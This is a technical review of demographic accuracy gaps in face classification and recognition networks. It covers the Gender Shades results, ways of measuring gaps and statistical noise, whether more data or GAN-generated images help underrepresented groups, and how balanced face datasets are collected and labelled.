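# Reducing accuracy gaps between groups with more diverse training sets and GAN-made images

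## The problem, the two remedies and how gaps are measured

Neural networks that analyse photographs of faces often make more errors on some demographic groups than on others. The groups with the most errors are frequently underrepresented, which here means that they have few people or images in the training set, whatever their share of the population. Two remedies change the training set. Researchers can collect more photographs until the dataset is balanced, with equal numbers from each listed group, or they can generate the missing images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces realistic pictures of people who do not exist. Researchers now also use the second remedy for medical images, and diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, have largely replaced GANs.

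### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, made the best-known measurement of such a gap. They tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that take a photograph of a face and return "male" or "female". The existing test sets suited the purpose badly: 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between the two continents, a strong contrast in skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the authors counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 the products misclassified these percentages of each group:

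| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the group figures, weighted by group size, average to the overall rate, as they would if the error rate were simply the share of faces misclassified. The abstract compares 34.7% with 0.8%, but these figures come from different vendors. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) mistakenly attributes both to one classifier. The widest gap within a single product is IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. All three vendors have since changed their products.

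The African portraits varied more in pose and tended to have lower resolution than the European ones, which could have produced the gap by itself. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of good and even quality. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, while no product exceeded 1.6% on lighter-skinned men, so picture quality is a poor explanation for the gap. The audit could not establish whether training data was the cause, because none of the companies disclosed what data its product was trained on. They also noted that skin colour might be a proxy for facial geometry, or for ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training photographs.

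### Classification, verification and identification

*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, not face recognition, though press coverage mostly ignored the distinction. Gender classification is a type of attribute classification, which assigns a label such as "smiling" or "female" to one image. Face recognition includes verification, which checks whether two images show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks, and identification, which searches for one face in a database of many people.

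A gap in one task may not appear in another. For example, a system can mistake many women for men and still tell those women apart. But classification and recognition both start by extracting useful features from a face, and Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* reports that experts consider this step the core difficulty in both tasks.

### How a network learns to tell people apart

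For recognition, the product of that first step is an embedding: a list of numbers into which the network turns a face, built so that two photographs of one person give similar lists. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, describe a training method that many later studies use. The training set consists of photographs with a name attached to each. The network converts each photograph into 512 numbers, which amount to a direction in a 512-dimensional space. A final layer holds one further direction for every person in the training set, a sort of centre for that person's photographs. For a photograph of person $y$, training reduces the loss

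$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the embedding and the right person's centre, the $\theta_j$ are the angles to everyone else's, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The margin $m$, set at 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees, makes the task harder than it need be: the loss becomes small only when the embedding is closer to its own centre than to any other with room to spare. Over the course of training the angle to the right centre falls from about 90 degrees to about 30.

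Engineers then discard the final layer, because its centres belong to people in the training set and the system will be used on people outside it. The system compares two new people by the angle between their embeddings, since features that separated thousands of training identities should also separate new ones.

That expectation is weakest for an underrepresented group. VGG-Face, an older recognition network, was trained on photographs of 2,622 people. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) could still obtain photographs of 2,271 of them, and in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* they counted 1,984 white, 211 black and 52 Asian people among these. To identify an Asian person from a photograph, a network trained on those 2,271 people would have to distinguish that person from more than 2,200 people who are not Asian and only 51 who are. Crude cues are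 enough for most of these distinctions, so learning the finer features that separate one Asian face from another reduces the loss only slightly.

Tian and colleagues examined the network's embeddings of 300 new people, 100 from each group. White faces were further apart than black or Asian faces, and the network identified a face more accurately the further it was from the average face (a correlation of 0.58). When they retrained the network on Asian faces alone, the advantage went to Asian faces, and with equal numbers from each group it disappeared. The number of people in each group does not fully explain the spacing, though. Black faces were closer together than Asian faces, even though there were four times as many black people as Asian people among the 2,271 they could count.

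Crowding persists in far stronger models. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) measured how densely the embeddings of other people surround a given face, and found higher densities around non-Caucasian faces (the datasets' label). The embeddings of each person's own photographs spread about as much in every group. The problem is therefore mostly that different people's embeddings are too close together, which makes a system more likely to accept a stranger as a match.

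### The two remedies

Common training sets are heavily imbalanced. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) report in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* that CASIA-WebFace, a widely used set, is 84.5% Caucasian, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian. Collecting more people from the underrepresented groups acts directly on the mechanism above, because it gives the loss more of their faces to separate. The standard example is BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four racial categories. However, as Bultygov and colleagues observe, balanced sets tend to be small, and a network that learns from fewer faces is usually less accurate overall.

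Synthesis promises to avoid the collecting. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks, which they compared to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, and turns it into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it is a real photograph from the training set. Training alternates between them on the objective

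$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it by making images that $D$ rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity, the contest has a single solution, where generated images follow exactly the distribution of the training data and $D$'s best answer is always ½. The proof does not cover real networks, whose capacity is limited. One failure they described is collapse, where $G$ turns many different latent vectors into the same image.

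Even an ideal GAN reproduces the proportions of its training data, so if 2% of the photographs show a group, 2% of the generated images will too. To produce a larger share of images of that group, researchers have to steer the generator. They can train it on the underrepresented group alone, supply the desired label along with the latent vector, or look for directions in latent space that change one attribute of the image.

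Another option is image-to-image translation, in which the generator alters an existing photograph instead of starting from random numbers alone. For example, it can keep the pose and lighting but change the person's apparent ancestry. The discriminator compares the results with real photographs of the target group, and an additional loss term usually penalises changes to features that should stay the same.

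Whether an image is usable depends on the task. Training an attribute classifier requires images with correct labels, while training a verification network requires several images of each invented person, in different poses and lighting, for thousands of invented people.

### Measuring a gap

A verification system accepts a pair of images when the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. Operators typically apply one threshold to everyone, so a group whose members have more similar embeddings gets more false matches. For example, if similarities between different people follow a bell curve and the threshold accepts 1 pair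 in 10,000, a group whose curve is half a standard deviation higher gets about six times as many false matches.

Many studies instead report accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set from Wang and colleagues. It has 6,000 image pairs for each of four racial categories, all chosen to be difficult. Half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that a few people were placed in more than one category, but the set remains a standard benchmark. An ArcFace network trained on CASIA-WebFace scored 92.15% on Caucasian pairs, 88.00% on Indian, 84.93% on African and 83.98% on Asian.

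Studies summarize four such accuracies in different ways. The gap between the best and worst groups is 8.17 points. The standard deviation across groups is 3.19 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by four, as is usual in this literature; dividing by three gives a figure 15% larger. *FineFACE* (2024), a study of attribute classifiers, also uses the ratio of best to worst accuracy. That ratio is 1.10 here, which makes the gap look small even though the two groups' *error* rates differ by a factor of two.

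A small spread in accuracy between groups can hide a large difference in their false match rates. Bultygov and colleagues compared two strong models whose accuracy across groups on RFW had standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.67. The first looks fairer, but its similarity scores for pairs of different people differed more between Caucasian faces and every other group. They therefore use the false match rate at one fixed threshold as the main measure. This is the better choice for anything like a deployed system, because accuracy computed with a separate threshold for each group hides the differences in false matches that a shared threshold causes. They also test pairs that cross racial categories, which RFW omits.

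Attribute classification has its own measure, the difference in equality of opportunity (DEO). *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) defines it as the absolute difference between two groups' false negative rates:

$$\text{DEO}=|P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=a)-P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=b)|$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $\hat Y$ is the classifier's prediction and $A$ is the group. A classifier that misses 10% of smiling women and 25% of smiling men has a DEO of 15 points. DEO depends on the classifier's threshold. It does not count false positives, so a classifier that labels every picture "smiling" has a DEO of zero.

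### Levelling down

Every measure so far, except the error rates themselves, improves when results get worse for the better-served group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for narrowing a gap by harming the groups that do well without helping the group that does badly. Their example is an imaginary screening system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Once its designers have raised detection for Black patients as far as they can, they could still close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low, but this would leave more cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

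Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of group A's images and 85% of group B's. Three changes might follow:

| Change | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Better features for B | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| A worsens, B stays put | 88 | 85 | 3 |
| Both worsen | 84 | 83 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the last column would choose the bottom row, which leaves group B worse off than doing nothing. The two bottom rows are both examples of levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) report the bottom row's pattern in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, where they tested published fairness methods on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. The methods improved fairness scores but lowered accuracy on the worst-served group. They recommend judging a model by its accuracy on that group. The gap is still worth reporting, but readers also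 need each group's accuracy to tell the second row from the fourth.

### How much of a gap is noise

A test set is a sample, and another 6,000 pairs would give a somewhat different score. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the $n$ pairs are independent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 85% on 6,000 pairs that is

$$\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/6000}\approx0.0046$$

or 0.46 percentage points for one group. The difference between two groups has a standard error of 0.65 points, so its 95% interval runs about 1.3 points either way. Taking the best and worst of four groups adds an upward bias: four groups with exactly equal true accuracy would show an average best-minus-worst gap of about 0.95 points by luck alone. ArcFace's gap of 8.17 points is far outside that range, whereas a method that trims a gap from 3.0 points to 2.5 may have done nothing. The noise shrinks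 as models improve, to about 0.15 points per group at 98.6% accuracy, but so do the gaps under comparison.

These figures are somewhat low because each category in RFW draws its pairs from 3,000 people or fewer. The average person appears at least three times, so one unusual face can cause errors in several pairs. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) show by simulation that methods which ignore this overlap can make two equally good algorithms look different.

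They also warn that the textbook confidence interval is unreliable for rare errors. Microsoft's 0.0% error rate on lighter-skinned men in *Gender Shades* is based on about 385 faces. The textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which is better suited to rare events, includes true error rates of up to about 1%. False matches can also be too rare to measure in a small test. At a threshold that falsely matches 1 pair in 10,000, a test with 3,000 ordinary different-person pairs would produce 0.3 false matches on average, so measuring that rate takes millions of comparisons.

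Comparing two models on the same pairs removes much of the noise, because a pair that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the pairs on which the models disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If two models are each 85% accurate and disagree on 6% of a group's 6,000 pairs, the standard error of that difference is 0.32 points, compared with 0.65 if they were tested on separate samples of that size. For a change in the gap between two groups, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.92. Few papers publish the pair-by-pair results needed for this calculation. The calculation also doesn't cover the randomness of training, since the same network trained twice from different starting weights will give two different gaps.

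## What statistical theory predicts about adding data from a scarce group

More images of an underrepresented group usually improve a network's accuracy on that group, but how much depends on what causes the errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into bias, variance and noise. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the variance.

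### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine training one type of classifier many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size, and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers on each image. There is also a best possible prediction for the image, the one that somebody who knew the true odds would make. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible predictions. Bias is the error added where the majority vote departs from the best prediction, and variance is the error added where single classifiers depart from the majority vote. (Where the vote is wrong, a dissenting classifier is right, so variance there lowers the error.) If $N_a$, $B_a$ and $V_a$ are the averages over group $a$, its error rate is $N_a+B_a+V_a$, and the gap between two groups is

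$$\left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|$$

Variance is high when a group has few examples or its members differ a lot from one another, and more examples reduce it. Bias arises when the model is too simple to fit both groups, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise arises when the input lacks the necessary information. For example, if a camera underexposes dark skin so badly that a smile is invisible, the remedy is a better camera rather than more photographs from the same one. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, a model can close the gap without new information only by making avoidable errors on the better-served group, which is called levelling down.

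They tested the idea on records and text rather than faces. With census data on 32,561 people, their classifier predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it missed high earners more often among women than among men. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap in false negative rates by 40%. But they estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data would still leave gaps of 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates, which suggests that variance was only part of the problem. For predicted book ratings, by contrast, they estimated that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender might remove the gap.

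A group's size was a poor guide to its error rate. In predictions of deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, even though white patients made up 70.8%.

### How error depends on a group's share

Chen and colleagues modelled each group's error as a curve that falls with the group's own sample size. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for what a network learns from everybody:

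$$\text{error}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the total. The own-group term, $\sigma_g^2n_g^{-p}$, is the error that only data from that group can reduce. The pooled term, $\tau_g^2n^{-q}$, is the error that data from any group can reduce, and the floor $\delta_g$ is the error that no amount of data removes. If each group has its own classifier, $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, $\sigma_g$ is zero and the groups' shares of the data do not matter.

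Rolf and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100% on five datasets, two of them made of images. In the first image dataset, a network decided whether the subject of a small photograph travels by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). Average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. In the second, a collection of skin lesion images, average error rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Between such extremes, average error hardly changed on any of the five datasets, though the errors of the separate groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often shift data towards the weaker group with little loss of overall accuracy.

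The fitted formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. For animals and vehicles, the exponent $p$ was close to 0.5, so halving the own-group term takes four times as many images. For the older skin patients, it was 0.2, so halving the term takes 32 times as many. But these estimates are unreliable. Rolf and colleagues also used fits from a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the shares of two genres in a new training set. Those shares gave a lower error on the worse-served genre than equal shares did, but over ten repetitions the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

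### Why equal shares need not give equal error

Take two groups, leave out the pooled term and the floor, and suppose that the error is $1/\sqrt{n_A}$ for group A and $2/\sqrt{n_B}$ for a harder group B. The constants are only illustrative. With 10,000 images in all, three ways of dividing them give:

| Images of A | Images of B | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.41% | 2.83% | 2.12% |
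| 3,865 | 6,135 | 1.61% | 2.55% | 2.08% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 2.24% | 2.24% | 2.24% |

With a balanced dataset, B's error is twice A's. Equal error requires four times as many images of B as of A, which raises A's error above its level under an equal split. If the groups are equally common among users, the split of 3,865 images of A to 6,135 of B gives the lowest average error. This follows from a general result of Rolf and colleagues: if group $g$ makes up a fraction $\gamma_g$ of the population, its best share of the training set is proportional to $(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$. With $p=0.5$ and two equally difficult groups, one that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the images, so even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should overrepresent small groups.

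Adding images instead of reallocating them avoids the loss to A, but if A keeps its 5,000, B needs 20,000 to reach the same 1.4% error. If B's error could not fall below 1.5%, no number of images would be enough.

For some tasks, changing each group's share of the training data barely affects accuracy. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trace this to how far apart two groups are in a network's internal features. They measure this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the two groups' features are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other among images with the same label, then changing the groups' shares when retraining the final layer cannot change either group's accuracy by more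 than $2\varepsilon$ plus any change in overall accuracy. When they retrained two chest X-ray models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, whereas balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the procedure raised accuracy by about 3 points. A face verification network has to encode what makes faces differ, so it may well separate demographic groups more than these models, which made yes-or-no diagnoses.

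### Too few images, or a group tied to the label

A shortage of images is easy to confuse with a correlation between group and label. Consider two training sets for a smile classifier:

| Training set | Smiling women | Unsmiling women | Smiling men | Unsmiling men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men are scarce | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Gender predicts smiling | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |

Two training sets can each contain 500 smiling men and still need different additions. In the first, men are scarce but gender carries no information about smiling, so the network just has few examples of men's smiles to learn from. This set needs more men, both smiling and unsmiling. The second is balanced by gender, with 5,000 women and 5,000 men, but 4,500 of the women are smiling and only 500 of the men are. A network that used only signs of gender, and nothing about the mouth, would be right 90% of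 the time on this set. On test images, it would tend to misclassify smiling men as unsmiling and unsmiling women as smiling. More photographs in the same proportions would leave this shortcut intact, so the useful additions are 4,000 smiling men and 4,000 unsmiling women.

Rolf and colleagues found a case where removing training data helped. Of their 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 came from one study, SONIC, which contained only benign lesions. Leaving SONIC out raised the area under the ROC curve on test images of the other studies' lesions from 0.890 to 0.905. This area is the chance that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. They suggest that the different proportions of benign and malignant lesions in SONIC and the other studies may be part of the reason.

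Attribute classifiers can have either problem or both. In face verification, the label is the person's identity, and all of a person's photographs belong to the same group, so this kind of misleading correlation does not arise. The scarce group mainly lacks distinct people, and ten more photographs of someone already in the training set help much less than adding ten new people.

### Reweighting, copying and new images

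A developer who cannot collect more photographs of a scarce group can reweight the existing ones. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by the group's target share divided by its share of the training set. A group with 2% of the images and a target of 50% gets a weight of 25, so one unusual photograph has 25 times its normal influence. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that in deep networks the weights mattered early in training but less and less as training continued, provided that the network could fit all its training data. Some standard settings, such as a penalty on large network weights, restored part of the effect. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helped most when a group was almost absent, but it helped less than a well-chosen training set would have.

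Oversampling adds copies of the underrepresented images to the training data. In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) show that for a rare class, the resulting error is, up to logarithmic factors, no worse than that of training on a balanced set with twice as many examples as the rare class has. If 200 of 10,000 images are rare, the balanced set has 400 images, about as many as would remain after discarding the common class's surplus.

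Discarding data from the larger group is a surprisingly strong method. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove that in the worst case no algorithm can reduce its excess error below a limit proportional to $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the smaller class. The limit does not depend on the size of the larger class, because even perfect knowledge of the common class doesn't show where the rare one is more likely. The same limit applies to groups whose images overlap little. The paper also cites a test on the CelebA photographs in which a network trained on 3% of the data reached 85.6% accuracy on its worst group, against 86.9% for the best method that used all the data. Worst cases are not typical, though, and on a language task in the same comparison, discarding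 data lowered accuracy by 9 points.

New photographs raise $n_{\min}$, and generated images would too if the generator were perfect. For an imperfect generator, Xia and Klusowski's bound adds a penalty proportional to the total variation distance between generated and real images of the rare class. A related analysis, *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), has a similar term for the generator's bias, which does not shrink as the amount of real data grows.

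### The information argument

There is a more basic objection to generated images. Suppose that a GAN learns from 200 photographs of a group and then produces 10,000 more. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that the 10,000 add nothing to what the 200 could already reveal about the group. Let $\theta$ describe the real population, $X$ the real data and $S$ the synthetic data. The probability of seeing both is

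$$p_\theta(X)\times q(S\mid X)$$

The generator's only information about the population comes from $X$, so $\theta$ does not appear in the second factor. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down $\theta$, and it depends on how the logarithm of this product changes with $\theta$. The second factor therefore drops out, and $X$ and $S$ together contain the same information about $\theta$ as $X$ alone. The random numbers in the latent vector don't add any either. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness adds no information unless it is correlated with the thing one wants to learn about.

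However, $X$ has to include everything that shaped the images. A generator already trained on a large outside collection of faces can contribute what it learned there. Human labels can also add information, as can a second network that checks whether two generated images show the same person. But much of the benefit then comes from the outside material, and the developer might do better to use it directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real images retrieved from the generator's own training data made better training material than generated ones. Developers can't retrieve images this way when that data is private or unavailable.

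### How generated images can still help

The theorem limits what an ideal analyst could learn from the data, but neural networks do not use data ideally. Adding mirrored and rotated copies of photographs improves classifiers, even though the copies contain no new observations of the population, because they encode the developer's knowledge that a rotated cat is still a cat. Dale and colleagues accept this use of synthetic data.

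Generated images can carry the information that a correlation is accidental. If smiling men are rare in the data, a generator can make images of them by combining what it learned about smiles, mostly from women, with what it learned about men. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* uses this approach.

Image generators can also transfer variation from one group to another. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples of the most common character and 5 of the rarest. They altered each image once, for example by changing the brightness of its background. The networks learned to ignore such changes in common characters but much less so in rare ones, and oversampling did not solve this because it repeats the same few variations. An image-to-image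 generator that learned the changes from all the characters and applied them to the rare ones worked better, and this method raised accuracy averaged over classes on several benchmarks. For faces, a generator could similarly learn variation in lighting and pose from well-represented groups and apply it to scarce ones. This relies on the variation being the same across groups, which is doubtful for lighting because dark and light skin reflect it differently.

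Finally, generated images can act as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting accidents of a small sample. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), which studies sequences of measurements, describes this as trading variance for bias: more synthetic samples remove sampling error, but not the errors built into the generator. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, derive a bound for image classifiers that contains the same trade. With $n$ real images and $\alpha$ generated ones for each, two of its terms are, in simplified form,

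$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{\text{TV}}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\,n}}$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between generated and real images and $c$ is a constant. Adding one generated image per real one cuts the sample-size term by 29%, and adding eight cuts it by two thirds, while the weight on the generator's inaccuracy climbs from 1 to 1.8. For the sum to fall, the distance must be small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 images and 0.1 for 100. A small sample therefore tolerates a cruder generator, but a generator trained on 100 images is also likely to be cruder.

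Kua and Song tested four types of generator, none of them GANs, with four classifiers on six datasets. They trained the generators only on the classifier's training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the three more faithful generators improved three of the classifiers. The fourth, which was the most accurate to begin with, did not improve or got slightly worse. Ordinary augmentation, such as flips, crops and colour changes, matched most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

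## How balanced face datasets are built, and on what terms

Photographs of new people add information about an underrepresented group, which copying or reweighting existing photographs cannot do. But dataset builders have to find the photographs, decide which group each person belongs to and check that the names are right. Studies of accuracy gaps rely heavily on FairFace for attribute classification, BUPT-Balancedface for training verification networks and RFW for testing them. IBM's Diversity in Faces and Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) matter mainly for how their makers obtained the photographs.

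| Dataset | People | Images | Source of photographs | Source of group labels | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Not identified | 108,501 | Mostly Flickr | Annotators, then a classifier | None reported |
| BUPT-Balancedface | 28,000 | 1.25 million | Celebrity photographs from the web | Nationality or a classifier | None reported |
| RFW | 12,000 | About 40,000 | Celebrity photographs from the web | Nationality or a classifier | None reported |
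| Diversity in Faces | Not identified | 970,000 | Flickr | No race labels | None |
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 | Paid participants | The participants | Yes, and revocable |

### Finding the photographs

An attribute classifier can learn from one photograph per person, so its training set can consist of strangers' snapshots. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) avoided public figures because professionals take most of their pictures, politicians tend to be older than average, and actors tend to be better looking. They also avoided web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return stereotypes. Most of their images come from YFCC-100M, a public archive of about 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

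FairFace started with 7,125 randomly chosen faces and used their labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs. It then adjusted how many images it took from each country, and stopped taking any from the United States and Europe once it had enough white faces. This finds scarce groups efficiently, but it probably makes race correlate with country in the finished dataset, and so with whatever else differs between countries' photographs, such as cameras, clothing and light. A classifier could use those differences as shortcuts.

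Verification networks need many named photographs of each person, which in practice has meant using celebrities. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built BUPT-Balancedface mainly from MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs from the web. They wanted 7,000 people in each of four categories, but MS-Celeb-1M yielded only about 5,000 Asian and 2,000 Indian people. It covers the top 100,000 names on a list of a million celebrities, so Wang and Deng picked out more Asians and Indians by nationality from the rest of the list and downloaded their pictures through Google. They also released BUPT-Globalface, which has 2 million images of 38,000 people, with the four categories in roughly the same proportions as in the world's population.

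RFW also comes from MS-Celeb-1M, so Wang and Deng removed everyone in RFW from their training sets. Otherwise, a network would score too well on people it had already seen. When Wang and colleagues built RFW, they checked it for overlap with two older training sets, CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2. They used an ArcFace network to find each person's nearest neighbour in those sets, and dropped the person from RFW if a human checker agreed that the two were the same person.

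### Sorting people into categories

Kärkkäinen and Joo designed their dataset to correct underrepresentation, and began with the categories of the US census. They counted Latino as a race, because they held that observers can judge it from a face, and made separate categories for Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people. With White and Black, this makes seven categories. They had also planned to include Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who are among the least represented in photo archives, but dropped these groups because they found too few images.

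Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the image if these did not agree either. They then trained a classifier on the labels, ran it over the same images and rechecked by hand the labels it disagreed with. This catches careless mistakes, but not mistakes that the workers made consistently, because the classifier will have learned those as well.

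For RFW, Wang and colleagues selected Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in an online database, and Caucasians and Africans by the race that Face++'s software estimated from their photographs. They accepted a person only if the software gave the same answer for most of that person's images, and they checked some low-confidence cases by hand. BUPT-Balancedface follows a similar procedure. Under the nationality rule, an American actor of Chinese descent would not count as Asian.

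### What the categories leave out

Each of these procedures labels people by their appearance or nationality, not by how they describe themselves. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* that BUPT-Balancedface puts every image into one of four categories, sometimes contrary to the person's actual or self-chosen identity. The filters also tend to remove people whose appearance is ambiguous, including many of mixed ancestry, so a system can fail on them without affecting the reported gap.

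Broad categories also hide differences within them. Suppose that 6,500 of the 7,000 Asian people in a balanced dataset are Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Filipino faces are still rare in it, so training on it does little to teach a network to tell them apart. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) introduced DiveFace, which uses even broader categories. It sorts 24,000 people into three ancestry groups, one of which covers sub-Saharan Africa, India and Bangladesh. Under this grouping, the ArcFace network that did better on RFW's Indian pairs than on its African ones would get a single score for both. The paper acknowledges the limitation and cites an estimate of more than 5,000 ethnic groups in the world.

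Finer categories leave fewer images in each, and annotators will disagree more often about categories that are similar. FairFace's seven categories average 15,500 images each. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, used a classifier trained on FairFace to label another dataset, but they used its four-category output, partly because East Asian and Southeast Asian faces are hard to tell apart. The group labels in the new test set were therefore guesses by a classifier that had learned from the impressions of FairFace's annotators.

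### Skin tone as an alternative

*Gender Shades* avoided racial categories by sorting people by skin type. Researchers now use at least three scales for this:

| Scale | Steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 types | How skin reacts to sunlight, though annotators often judge it from a photograph |
| Monk | 10 tones | Comparison with a set of colour swatches |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) | Continuous | Calculated from the colour of the skin in the image |

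Dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale to predict sunburn, and it distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-tone scale to cover darker skin better. ITA needs no human judgement at all. It is

$$\text{ITA}=\frac{180^\circ}{\pi}\arctan\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}$$

where $L^*$ is the lightness of the skin from 0 to 100 and $b^*$ is its yellowness. A higher angle means lighter skin. But a camera records the light as well as the skin. If a face has $L^*=70$ and $b^*=15$, its ITA is 53 degrees, which counts as light. If weaker light lowers $L^*$ to 60 and leaves $b^*$ alone, the angle falls to 34 degrees and the same person moves down a class, to intermediate.

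Kärkkäinen and Joo label race instead, partly because of this sensitivity to lighting. They also object that skin colour varies a great deal within each group and is a single dimension, while race involves many. In FairFace, the ITA values of East Asian and white faces overlap so much that skin colour can't be used to tell the two groups apart. A developer who balanced a dataset by skin tone alone could therefore end up with almost no East Asian faces.

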